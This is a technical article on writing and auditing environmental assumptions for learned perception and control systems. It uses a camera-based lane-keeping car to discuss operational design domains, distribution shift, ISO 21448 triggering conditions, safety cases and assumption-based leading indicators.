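# Stating and Auditing the Environmental Assumptions of Learned Perception and Control Systems

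## What an environmental assumption is

A lane-keeping system steers a car so that it stays between the painted lines of its lane. The running example here uses a camera behind the windscreen and a neural network, a program that engineers fit to recorded examples instead of writing its rules by hand. From each camera image, the network estimates the car's sideways offset, which is the distance and direction from the middle of the lane to the middle of the car. A second program, the controller, turns this offset into a steering angle. The car moves, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats many times a second. A closed loop is a cycle like this one, in which a system senses, acts, changes its own situation and senses again.

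An *environmental assumption* is a statement about a system's surroundings that could be false and that must be true for a claim about the system to hold. The claim that the car keeps its lane, for example, depends on the paint being visible, the sun not shining straight into the lens, and the tyres gripping well enough for the car to go where the front wheels point. It also depends on the delay between image and steering staying below some limit. Any of these conditions could fail on a given day. The delay matters because at 30 metres per second, a car with a delay of 0.2 seconds travels six metres before it responds to anything in the image.

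The car's designers chose some of its assumptions. They decided that it would steer by paint, and to build the controller somebody had to enter figures for tyre grip and the largest delay, which a colleague can find and dispute. The network can absorb other assumptions from its training data without anyone choosing them. If the training images were recorded mostly around midday, the network had few low-sun images to fit, and its estimates are dependable only while the sun is high. The network may also respond to the edge of a grass verge if the verge ran at the same distance from the paint in nearly every recording, and the engineers may not find out until the car reaches a road without one.

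In his 1995 robot vision paper *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*, Horswill explained that hidden assumptions are hard to uncover in advance because "we may unconsciously choose test data that fit them." For example, a network trained on images from midday drives will pass if the test images come from the same drives.

### From a proof to a road

A *guarantee* is a claim about a system's behaviour derived, by proof or analysis, from stated assumptions. If a lane is 3.5 metres wide and a car is 1.8 metres wide, a centred car has 0.85 metres on each side. Engineers would like to guarantee that the car's offset from the centre never exceeds 0.85 metres. They can prove this about a model of the car, but not directly about the physical car. The model consists of equations for how the car moves and a limit on how wrong the offset estimate may be.

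Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out what it takes to carry such a result over to the road. Their subject is cyber-physical systems, meaning machines in which software controls a physical process, and they describe any such case by four things:

- $w$, the real system: this car, with its camera, tyres and computer.
- $e$, the environment it meets in operation, such as the curvature of the road, the light, the weather and what other people do.
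- $m$, the model.
- $x$, the material that existed before operation began: training data, calibration logs, the trained network.

They write $u = (w, e, m, x)$ for all four together. The link between proof and road is then

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \land (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G).$$

Here $\models$ means "satisfies", $\land$ means "and", and $\Rightarrow$ means "implies". $\hat{G}$ is the abstract guarantee about the model and its data, $G$ is the operational guarantee about the real car on the real road, and $A$ is the assumption. So if the model and its data satisfy the abstract guarantee, and the assumption holds for the whole combination, then the real car in its surroundings satisfies the operational guarantee.

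For the lane-keeping car, $\hat{G}$ might be that the modelled car never strays more than 0.85 metres as long as its offset estimates are wrong by at most 0.3 metres. $A$ would then be that the actual network, on the actual road, is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres, that the tyres grip at least as well as they do in the model, and that the delay is no longer than in the model. The clauses about grip and delay compare the world with the model, so $A$ has to range over all four ingredients, not just $e$. An environmental assumption is the part of $A$ that concerns the surroundings. It must also help make the arrow true. "There is paint on the road" is an assumption, but it is far too weak for this proof.

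Li and colleagues require an assumption to be both satisfiable and falsifiable, that is, true in some possible cases and false in others. If the assumption is "the delay is below 50 milliseconds" and the network alone needs 80, no car can satisfy it. The implication from assumption to guarantee still holds, because an implication with a false premise always does, but the guarantee covers nothing. An unfalsifiable assumption has the opposite fault of ruling nothing out. Li and colleagues therefore excluded statements like "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" from their survey, since no observation could count against them.

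Li and colleagues also call an assumption a "necessary condition" for the guarantee, but in their formula it is only part of a sufficient condition. The difference matters when reading driving records. If glare spoils the estimate for half a second on a straight road, the assumption has failed and the guarantee no longer applies, but the car may well stay in its lane anyway. A year without lane departures therefore does not show that the assumption held all year. However, if the proof is correct and the car left its lane, then something in $A$ was false.

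### Domain knowledge

The idea is older than learned components. In the 1990s Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked on a basic problem in software engineering, namely what it means for a program to do what its customer wants. Zave dates the mature version of their framework to a joint paper of 1997, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the core of it in one line:

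$$E, S \vdash R.$$

$R$ is the requirement, a condition in the world that the customer wants to be true. $S$ is the specification, which covers only what the machine does at its boundary with the world. $E$, which the joint paper calls domain knowledge, describes how the world behaves regardless of what the machine does. The sign $\vdash$ means that $R$ follows logically from $E$ and $S$ alone, so a fact that everybody took for granted shows up as a gap in the deduction.

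In Jackson's lift example, the program can only switch a motor and read sensors. Everything else depends on facts about the lift. The sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wears until the car travels 12 inches after the motor goes off, the same program will stop the car 3.75 inches above the floor, even though it still meets its specification exactly.

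The boundary between machine and environment can be drawn in different places. Jackson points out that for the developers of an operating system's kernel, the rest of the same computer is environment. Similarly, the delay in the lane-keeping car is part of the controller's environment, even though it arises inside the car. Jackson also insists that $E$ must describe the world as it will be once the machine is running in it, and warns that the resulting traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. For example, "the driver watches the road" may be true of a car without lane keeping but become false a month after the driver gets used to having it.

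van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, divides the contents of $E$ more finely. Domain properties hold because of natural laws. Domain hypotheses are descriptions that might fail, and expectations are things that people or devices ought to do but that the machine cannot make them do. The review's running example is an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the engine speeds up when, and only when, the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioning starts, the engine speeds up, and the handbrake lets go.

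A hypothesis can also be mistaken for a natural law. The standard example is the accident of an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw in 1993. Van Lamsweerde suggests that its braking logic may have rested on the false assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway. An analysis hosted by the University of Bielefeld gives the actual conditions. Reverse thrust and the spoilers, panels that reduce the wing's lift, would deploy only with both main wheels on the ground, or with one on the ground and spinning at a rate equivalent to at least 72 knots. The wheel brakes had a separate spin condition. The aircraft came in fast, so it pressed only lightly on its wheels, and they aquaplaned on three millimetres of water. According to the *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the left landing gear leg did not compress enough for the computer to register a landing,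 and the spoilers and reversers deployed about nine seconds late. The assumption that an aircraft on the runway weighs down both legs was therefore also false.

### Polly's carpet

Horswill came to the same problem from robot vision. His mobile robot Polly gave tours of the seventh floor of the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT. To avoid obstacles, it had to turn towards the side with more free floor. Its program started at the bottom of each column of the camera image and moved up until it met a pixel with texture. The plain region below was carpet, and the robot turned to where that region was tallest. This took much less computation than stereo, the usual general method, which matches features between two camera images, computes the distance to each, and finds which parts of the floor are clear.

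Horswill asked under what conditions the cheap method does the work of the general one. The set of environments in which an agent works is its *habitat*, and a *habitat constraint* is a condition on the environment that helps to describe that set. If a general system $g$ has habitat $H_g$, and a specialised system $s$ behaves identically wherever constraints $C_1$ to $C_n$ hold, then

$$H_s \supseteq H_g \cap C_1 \cap \dots \cap C_n.$$

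That is, $s$ works at least wherever $g$ works and all the constraints hold. It may also work elsewhere, since a constraint can be stricter than necessary. $g$ also depends on assumptions. A plain carpet has no features for stereo to match, so a stereo system works there only if it fills in the missing depths with a flat surface, which is a guess about office floors.

Polly's *ground-plane constraint* is that every obstacle stands on a flat floor, with no part overhanging the area where it touches. Polly can therefore use height in the image as a proxy for distance. For a level camera at height $h$ with focal length $f$, a point on the floor at distance $Z$ appears $fh/Z$ below the horizon, so farther points on the floor appear higher. A pyramid resting on its base satisfies the constraint, but one balanced on its tip violates it. The nearest part of the balanced pyramid is in the air and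 appears higher in the image than the floor beneath it, so Polly overestimates its distance.

The floor-texture constraint, which Horswill calls the *background-texture constraint*, lets a robot detect obstacles by detecting texture. It requires that the floor have only markings finer than some limit, that every obstacle have some coarser markings, that the light be even, and that nothing come closer to the camera than a set distance. Markings look finer from farther away, so a filter that responds only to coarse patterns will never respond to the floor. Horswill also sets out to prove that the filter will always respond to obstacles, but this is less certain because distance makes their markings look finer too. The filter may miss a distant obstacle until the robot gets closer, so the constraint, though carefully written, is slightly too weak to support that claim.

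This bookkeeping is useful because it pairs each constraint with one simplification. On a patterned carpet, a designer would have to replace only the texture detector, perhaps with a colour detector, and could leave the reasoning about height unchanged.

Horswill (1993), in *Polly*, reported tests of the robot beyond its home floor. Its corridor following worked on the third through eighth floors but not on the ninth, where the robot braked for reflections of the ceiling lights in the shiny floor. Strong shadows also stopped it, as did boundaries between carpets of different colours until Horswill added a special case for them. These errors only delayed the robot. A more serious error arose at Brown University, where the line between floor and wall was in places too faint for the edge detector, so the program could miss a wall.

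Polly also had a component more like the lane-keeping network. It recognised the laboratory's kitchen by comparing the camera image with a stored picture. It succeeded eight times in ten when Polly was heading west, and failed completely after somebody moved the water bottles in the kitchen doorway. Using the stored picture meant assuming that the bottles would stay put, though nobody had chosen that assumption.

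### Kinds of shift

Since nobody can list everything that a network has absorbed, engineers often make the blanket assumption that conditions in use resemble those behind the data. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions that produced a system's training or test data and those it meets in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, writes it as $p_{\text{train}} \neq p_{\text{test}}$, where $p$ is the probability of each combination of input and correct answer. A lane-keeping network trained on dry motorways faces a distribution shift when drivers use it on narrow, snowy roads. Li and colleagues give "no distribution shift" as their example of an assumption that involves all four of their ingredients. This assumption is satisfiable, and statistical tests can falsify it.

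The probability of an image together with an offset is a product of two factors:

$$p(\text{image}, \text{offset}) = p(\text{image}) \times p(\text{offset} \mid \text{image}).$$

A *covariate shift* changes how often different inputs occur, but not the distribution of correct answers for each input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained only on daytime images and then used at night.

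In a *concept shift* the second factor changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer, or the same possible answers with different probabilities. Suppose a road authority rules that yellow temporary lines override the white ones. A photograph showing both is identical before and after the ruling, but the correct lane centre has moved. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a subtler case, in which a traffic-signal controller takes the number of vehicles in each lane as input. Identical counts can lead to very different traffic over the next few minutes once the wider pattern of travel has changed. Some definitions, including the one in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also require the frequencies of the inputs to stay the same. The broader definition without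 this condition suits roads better, because roadworks tend to change the images and the answers together.

Real cases do not always fall neatly into one category. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the answer for a given input as a probability distribution rather than a single value, which allows for hidden causes and noise. For example, a frame too dark to show any paint fits any offset, so the best answer is a distribution of offsets that depends on where cars usually drive when frames are that dark. If cars keep closer to the centre line at night than in an unlit tunnel by day, the same black frame has a different correct distribution in each setting, and going from day to night is partly a concept shift.

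A shift and a broken assumption can also occur without each other. If the maker starts selling the car in a hilly region, bends become more common, which is a covariate shift, but the network's error may stay under 0.3 metres on every bend. Glare, on the other hand, may ruin one image in ten thousand both in training and in use. This involves no shift, but a guarantee that requires the error bound to hold on every image loses its support on the ruined ones.

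### Writing, checking and auditing

Writing an environmental assumption means stating it in a form that could be false. "The road is not too slippery" is too vague to test, but "the friction coefficient between tyre and road is at least 0.5" can be tested, given a rule for measuring it. Jackson calls such a recognition rule a designation, and cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to show the harm when one is missing. A panel light there indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the light tracked the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, not the valve's position. "The paint is visible" also needs a designation, since a camera may not detect paint that a driver can see. Engineers of automated driving call the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work, such as road type, weather and time of day, its operational design domain.

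Checking before release means comparing the written statement with evidence while there is still time to change the design. Engineers can measure friction on wet test tracks or go through the list with people who know the roads. Van Lamsweerde describes a more systematic method called obstacle analysis, in which engineers negate the statement and look for what could make the negation true, continuing until experts can judge how likely each cause is. For grip, the causes would include ice, wet leaves, spilt oil and worn tyres.

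Auditing in use means comparing the statement with what the car encounters after release. This can be done during operation, with a runtime monitor (a program that checks whether a stated condition still holds), or later, from the car's logs. A check before release cannot replace this audit, because the world keeps changing. Rushby (2022) argued in *Models and their Validation and their Role in Perception* that waiting for the outcomes of real driving decisions gives evidence too rarely and too late. Rushby proposed that an autonomous vehicle should constantly predict what its perception system will report next, and treat a large prediction error as a sign that its picture of the world is wrong.

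Rushby also described how this can fail. If a perception system cannot detect red cars, it reports none, the vehicle predicts none, and the prediction error stays at zero until the collision. An earlier prediction error may occur if a blue car pulls in ahead of the red one and disappears from view, since the system has detected nothing that could hide it. Rushby proposed adding a second perception system trained on different data. In the lane-keeping car, the driver can provide some of the same independence, because each logged manual steering correction marks a time and place to check whether the network estimated the offset correctly.

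## What standards and safety cases require to be written down

Automotive engineers already keep one list of statements about a car's surroundings, its operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from J3016, a document from the engineering society SAE International that defines the levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that drives itself everywhere). Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) quote the definition from the 2018 edition of J3016 in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. An ODD may include "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. The lane-keeping car has an ODD even though it is only at level 1, where the car helps with steering or speed and the driver does the rest.

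The British Standards Institution published a checklist of such conditions in 2020 as PAS 1883. Its international counterpart is ISO 34503, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), which has the same three groups at the top:

- Scenery elements stay in one place. They include the type of road, its curves, lane markings and junctions.
- Environmental conditions are the weather, airborne particles, light and, less obviously, the vehicle's data connection.
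- Dynamic elements move. They are the other traffic and the vehicle itself.

A developer who follows ISO 34503 must give an objective measure for every condition. If a system can handle only light rain, the ODD should state a figure, such as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Conditions can depend on one another, so a vehicle might have a top speed of 70 km/h on dry days and 40 km/h in rain. A broad heading includes everything listed under it unless the developer narrows it. ISO lists clear, blurred, temporary and absent markings under "lane marking", so a developer who writes only "lane marking" has included roads with no lane markings.

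An ODD describes the conditions engineers designed a vehicle for, which may differ from the conditions where people drive it. ISO 34503 calls the latter the target operational domain. If a maker designs a car for dry motorways and sells it in northern Norway, the target domain includes months of snow that the ODD does not cover. ISO concedes that in practice no ODD will cover everything in the target domain, so a vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its ODD. It also needs software to detect that it has left, but ISO 34503 sets no requirements for this. Testers should try the vehicle inside its ODD, across the boundary, and outside, where the system should not switch on.

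ASAM, an association that sets data formats for vehicle development, has a format called OpenODD that makes ODDs readable by programs. Engineers use it to write rules that include or exclude conditions. They can write an ODD in several notations, including spreadsheets and YAML (a plain-text format of names and values), and convert it from one to another. Such a format is needed partly because terms are unclear. Andreas Richter of Volkswagen said at a 2026 ASAM seminar that the industry is not always clear about what "ODD", "service area" and "scenarios" mean, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

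A short ODD for the lane-keeping car might look like this, in a simplified YAML layout:

```
include:
  road_type: motorway
  lane_marking: clear
  lane_width: at least 3.5 m
  curve_radius: at least 500 m
  time: sunrise to sunset
  rainfall: less than 2.5 mm/h
  speed: 60 to 110 km/h
exclude:
  heavy_fog: visibility below 60 m
  snow_on_road: any
  road_works: any
conditional:
  if rainfall above 0: speed at most 80 km/h
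```

In the table that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use for an automated parking system, the most severe of five fog classes begins at the 60-metre limit. The list has no entry for the delay between image and steering because that delay arises inside the car, but the guarantee depends on it just as much.

### From weather to images

"No heavy fog" names a kind of weather, but the network never receives the weather as an input. It receives pixels, and it can find the paint only if the paint is brighter than the road in the image. Let $D_0$ be that difference in clear air, measured on the camera's scale from 0 to 255. Fog scatters light, and the difference shrinks with distance $d$ roughly as

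$$D = D_0\, e^{-3d/V},$$

where $V$ is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. (This is Koschmieder's law from 1924, and the example supposes that the camera's exposure stays fixed.)

Suppose the network looks 40 metres ahead, and tests found that its error stays within 0.3 metres only when $D$ is at least 20. Fresh paint might have a $D_0$ of 120, which gives a $D$ of about 16 at the edge of the ODD, where visibility is 60 metres. The network is therefore unreliable there, even though the car is still inside its ODD. To keep $D$ at 20 or above, fresh paint needs a visibility of at least 67 metres, and half-worn paint, with a $D_0$ of 60, needs at least 109 metres. Badly worn paint, with a $D_0$ of 15, fails even on a clear day, so no single fog limit is right for all three. The entry "lane marking: clear" might exclude the worst paint, but only if somebody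 has defined "clear" by measuring a property that also affects what the camera sees.

When the sun is low, water on the road can also reflect so much light into the lens that the road looks as bright as the paint. The ODD above doesn't rule this out, because the drive takes place in daylight and the rain is light.

The ODD therefore supports the guarantee only if the network's error stays within the bound in every condition the ODD permits, and in this example it does not. The maker could fix part of the problem by raising the fog limit to 110 metres, but would then have to assume that $D_0$ is at least 60 on every road in the ODD. Adding contrast to the ODD would not help the driver, who cannot measure it, and ISO wants an ODD that its users can understand. It is better to keep two connected lists, one of road and weather conditions and one of image properties.

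Aviation engineers already work with two such lists. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) advises applicants to define operating conditions for the whole system and an ODD for the learned component, and to trace the parameters of one to the other. Requirements on the training and test data follow from the ODD. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi and colleagues (2024) worked through this for a landing aid that finds the runway in a camera image. They translated constraints on the system into properties of images, so that engineers could check a data set for them.

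Simple geometry illustrates such a translation. Suppose a landing aid must find a runway 45 metres wide from three nautical miles, or 5,556 metres, with a camera whose image is 2,000 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees. The focal length is then 1,732 pixels, and the runway appears $1732 \times 45 / 5556 \approx 14$ pixels wide. The condition "from three nautical miles" becomes "runways from 14 pixels wide", and an engineer can count how many training images show a runway of that size. For the lane-keeping car, the engineer would count images with a $D$ between 20 and 30, on straights and on bends. A data set with 100,000 foggy images might contain none of these if the test drivers avoided thick fog.

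### Operating conditions from data

Writing the first list by hand is hard when conditions interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose to compute it from records of past operation. Each record is a point $x$ whose coordinates are measured conditions, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed. The algorithm takes these steps:

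1. Sort the records into those that belong to the ODD and those known to lie outside it. Set some of the good records aside, and merge near-duplicates among the rest.
2. Centre a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i(x)$ on every remaining good record. It equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. Where records are dense it is wide, and around isolated records it is narrow.
3. Combine the functions into one score, $\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - \alpha_i(x))$. If two records each contribute 0.5 at some point, the score there is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.
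4. Compute the score at each bad record. If it is above a set maximum, shrink the function that contributes most, and repeat until every bad record is below the maximum.
5. Use the good records set aside in step 1 to choose a threshold that wrongly excludes only a small share of such records, for instance 10%. A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches the threshold.

The maximum in the fourth step must be below the final threshold so that every known bad record falls outside the ODD. The widths come from the distances between neighbouring records, so nobody has to set them by hand, and the same records always produce the same ODD.

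Christensen and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system with separate components for vertical and horizontal manoeuvres. They built the two ODDs from 622,110 and 385,925 records, respectively. Engineers had already specified the true operating ranges, so the team could check the computed ODDs against them on a million test points. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the true ranges, whereas accepting every point would have been right for only 79% and 74%. However, with the threshold set for 10% wrongful exclusions, the method accepted only 59% of the permissible points for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one. The 10% applies only to new conditions that resemble the records, and the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the permitted ranges.

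A simpler method is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the records. It does badly when the safe region has a hole, such as a combination of altitude and speed that is unsafe though each value is common by itself. In a test with such a hole, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of the points in it. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had bad records from the hole. The new method is less dependable with many conditions and few records. In a sparse synthetic test with five conditions and a fixed threshold, the overlap between the computed and true regions was at most 3% of their combined area under the standard rule for widths, and up to 59% with a narrower setting.

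These are good results for a method that describes the conditions a system has encountered. Christensen and colleagues are clear that those conditions are not necessarily safe, so a dangerous condition in the records stays in the ODD unless somebody labels it as bad. They also drew their test points from the same processes as the records, so the results do not cover a distribution shift. A more basic limit is that people still have to choose the variables that define the boundary. If the lane-keeping car's logs contain rainfall and visibility but no measure of contrast, the algorithm will draw a careful boundary in rain and visibility that does not account for worn paint.

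### Whether the conditions can be specified at all

One objection to requiring written assumptions for learned systems is that engineers may not be able to write them. Engineers train a network to find lanes because nobody managed to write down rules for what a lane looks like, and stating the conditions under which the network works may require those same rules.

But stating an assumption is a smaller task than writing a rule for finding paint. The rule has to give the right answer for every image, whereas the statement "$D$ is at least 20" only marks off the images on which engineers have evidence about the network. This is enough to justify writing down some assumptions, but it gives no reason to think that the list will ever be complete. The network that follows a grass verge, for example, relies on an assumption that no one would think to write down.

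Hazard analysis can add conditions to the list. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance start with an event that must not happen, such as a parking system failing to detect a pedestrian, and use a fault tree to trace its possible causes back to measurable conditions. They find that obstacle detection depends on rain, fog, snow, lighting and the angle of the sun. An engineer who did the same for lane keeping would probably have found the missing entry about low sun.

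They then refine the limits by fitting a decision tree, a learned set of if-then rules, to simulated drives. In heavy rain at higher speeds, one pair of rules puts the car inside its ODD when the fog value is at most 2,615 and outside it when the value is greater. If that value is visibility in metres, as in their table of conditions, the rules put fog inside the ODD and clearer air outside it. This could result from which drives were simulated. Learned limits can contain hidden assumptions of their own, so they need sceptical review, but they are short enough for an engineer to read and reject.

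A last reply accepts that the list is incomplete and relies on monitoring the system after release. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines one example, the European Union's 2022 approval rules for automated driving, which limit a system to an ODD, test it in scenarios, and continue the assessment on public roads. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty about how these systems behave, and that the public become subjects in an experiment that continues after the cars are on sale. This is fair as a description, but ordinary cars also reveal defects on the road. The practical issue is whether makers state beforehand what they are unsure of and what observation would make them stop.

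### Triggering conditions

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. For example, when low sun on a wet road hides the lane markings, the camera, network and steering motor may all be working as designed. The hazard comes from a *functional insufficiency*, which is either a gap in the specification or a performance limit. A *triggering condition* is the specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off the harmful reaction, here the low sun on the wet road.

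Engineers search for possible triggering conditions, estimate the harm, and then improve the system or restrict its use. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers reduce the known hazardous scenarios through analysis and targeted tests. The unknown ones are harder to reduce, and engineers look for them by driving in varied conditions, in simulation and on roads, until the remaining risk meets a criterion set beforehand. Once engineers find that low sun on wet roads is hazardous, it becomes a known scenario, and the maker might add to the ODD a requirement that the sun be at least ten degrees above the horizon when the road is wet.

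A triggering condition is close to a violation of an environmental assumption, but it is narrower because it must contribute to a hazard. Half a second of glare may be harmless on a straight road, but at the start of a bend it can cause the car to enter the next lane.

Severity therefore needs its own entry, and measurements in *When and How Severely* (2026) support this. The paper studies driving models that produce written reasoning along with a planned path. For each driving situation, it reports the disturbance strength at which the path's average error first exceeds a 15% budget, and how often the consequences are severe once the disturbance changes the model's reasoning. Passing another vehicle and responding to a stop sign had the same threshold, but the consequences were mild for passing and severe for the stop sign. An ODD that listed only the threshold would treat the two situations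 alike. The paper proposes entering the threshold in the ODD and also using it as a triggering condition under ISO 21448, with the severity figure beside it.

### Claims and doubts in a safety case

Together, this material has to justify releasing the car. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims that together support it below, and evidence at the bottom. The notation has separate symbols for context, which fixes what a claim is about, and for assumptions, which are statements the argument uses without supporting them.

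*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) gives an example safety argument for automated trucks driving between freight hubs. The top claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. The supporting claims are that the truck correctly classifies the current conditions and recognises when they are no longer permissible. A possible third is that this recognition leads to a safe manoeuvre. An excerpt from the ODD appears as context rather than as an assumption, which is sensible because an argument about leaving the ODD would be pointless if it assumed that the truck always stays inside.

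For the lane-keeping car, "the ODD requires a visibility of 110 metres" is context, while "on every road in the ODD, $D_0$ is at least 60" is an assumption unless the maker can offer a survey of the roads as evidence. Using the same symbol for both would obscure the assumption, which is the statement most likely to fail.

A safety case can also record reasons for doubt. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that engineers actively look for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it, then write each one into the argument and answer it. One defeater for the lane-keeping car is that all the paint measurements came from roads resurfaced in the last three years. The maker can answer it by measuring older roads or removing them from the ODD. Otherwise, it can accept the doubt as a remaining risk and record who accepted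 it. If an argument records no doubts, a reader cannot tell whether its writers looked for any.

### Testing the claims in the field

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles, uses *safety performance indicators* to check the safety argument against what happens after release. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or in doubt, even if nobody was hurt.

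Suppose the lane-keeping car's safety case includes the claim that the offset error exceeds 0.3 metres in at most one image in 100,000. (The proof assumes that the error never exceeds 0.3 metres, but no amount of driving can show that.) After each drive, a slower program recomputes the offset using a precise map. If 1,000 of 40 million images in one month have errors above 0.3 metres, the rate is one in 40,000. The claim has then failed, even if every car stayed in its lane, and the engineers know which branch of the argument to re-examine.

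The same phrase can have a looser meaning. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a paper on safety performance indicators to the United Nations group that drafts rules for automated driving. The paper covers outcomes such as crashes and precursors such as near misses. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects regulatory documents, it reports a test on a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the time left until a collision scored 0.832. These indicators are good at recognising danger, but a maker could not use them to detect that the paint has worn out, because the gap to the car ahead can be comfortable while the lane-keeping car drifts.

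### Leveson's assumption-based indicators

In the 2015 paper *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, proposes monitoring the assumptions behind a design. She observes that accidents often follow when one of these assumptions was false from the start or became false later. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has failed or is getting dangerously weak, seen early enough for somebody to act.

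Designers first record each assumption when they make it, along with the part of the design that depends on it, because this is hard to reconstruct ten years later, when the people who knew have left. They then choose a sign that would show the assumption failing, and decide how and when to check for it. They assign a response and a person responsible for it before any warning arrives, because a manager who has to decide what a warning means while a product is late can usually find a reason to ignore it.

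Leveson adapted part of this from assumption-based planning, which the RAND Corporation developed for the US Army. That method includes *shaping actions*, which help keep an assumption true, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. It also includes *signposts*, which are events or dates at which people must re-examine the assumption. An entry for the lane-keeping car could read as follows.

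| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | On every road in the ODD, the paint is at least 60 levels brighter than the road in clear air. |
| What depends on it | The fog limit of 110 metres, and through it the 0.3-metre error bound. |
| Warning sign | For any kilometre of road, the monthly median on clear, dry days falls below 70. An image in which the program finds no paint counts as zero. |
| Shaping action | At 70, send the location to the road authority and ask for new paint. |
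| Hedging action | At 60, switch off lane keeping on that kilometre and tell drivers in advance. |
| Signposts | Any change of camera or network, any new country of sale, and every March after the snowploughs have stopped. |
| Owner | The head of perception safety, who has authority to switch the function off. |

The warning comes at 70 so that the road authority has time to repaint, which is a year if paint loses about ten levels a year. The rule about images without paint prevents a more serious mistake. The program can measure contrast only where it has found a line, so if it skipped the other images, a road whose paint had vanished would drop out of the average and the average would rise. Even with this rule, the measurement comes from the camera whose view is in doubt, so it would be wise to compare it once a year with the road authority's own survey.

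An entry like this takes an afternoon to write, and a full safety case may need hundreds. The hardest part of Leveson's approach is keeping them all up to date as the design changes. The approach also covers only assumptions that people have recorded.

### Rules for cars and aircraft

Regulators are starting to require parts of this. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved a set of regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations of this kind. One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, is still legally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying treaty on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027. A parallel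 text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a separate treaty.

Both apply to systems that do the driving themselves, so they don't cover the lane-keeping car with its attentive driver. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley writes that the draft of the global text emphasizes defining the ODD. Manufacturers must also monitor their systems in operation, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use the lessons to revise their list of hazards. Vehicles must carry a device to record safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

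The safety case must also cover the links between ODD parameters. An April 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that these links exist between particular values as well as between conditions. The earlier figures for fog and paint are an example, since the visibility the car needs depends on how worn the paint is.

Much will depend on how authorities read the safety cases, and Regulation 185 leaves some gaps for them to fill. A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements in the regulation that have no matching assessment provision. Another concerns the open question of what a vehicle should record after it has left its ODD, which is when an auditor would most want the data. Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single network does everything from perception to decisions.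 Without a separate offset estimate, a maker cannot make a claim such as "the error is at most 0.3 metres", and the cause of an accident is harder to find.

European aviation guidance covers the learned component in more detail. EASA's concept paper is guidance for applicants, and in November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on turning such guidance into detailed specifications. Applicants need an ODD for the component and a way to monitor whether its inputs stay inside that ODD. They must also plan which data to record in service, and set measures and thresholds to check that the design assumptions still hold. Christensen and colleagues propose their score for this kind of monitoring because it falls gradually as conditions move away from the records and can give a warning before the boundary is reached. Reports to authorities under the UN rules concern occurrences, so an authority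 might not learn of fading lane paint until a car had left its lane. An indicator that tracks the assumption about lane paint could alert the manufacturer a year earlier.

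## What published guarantees state and leave out

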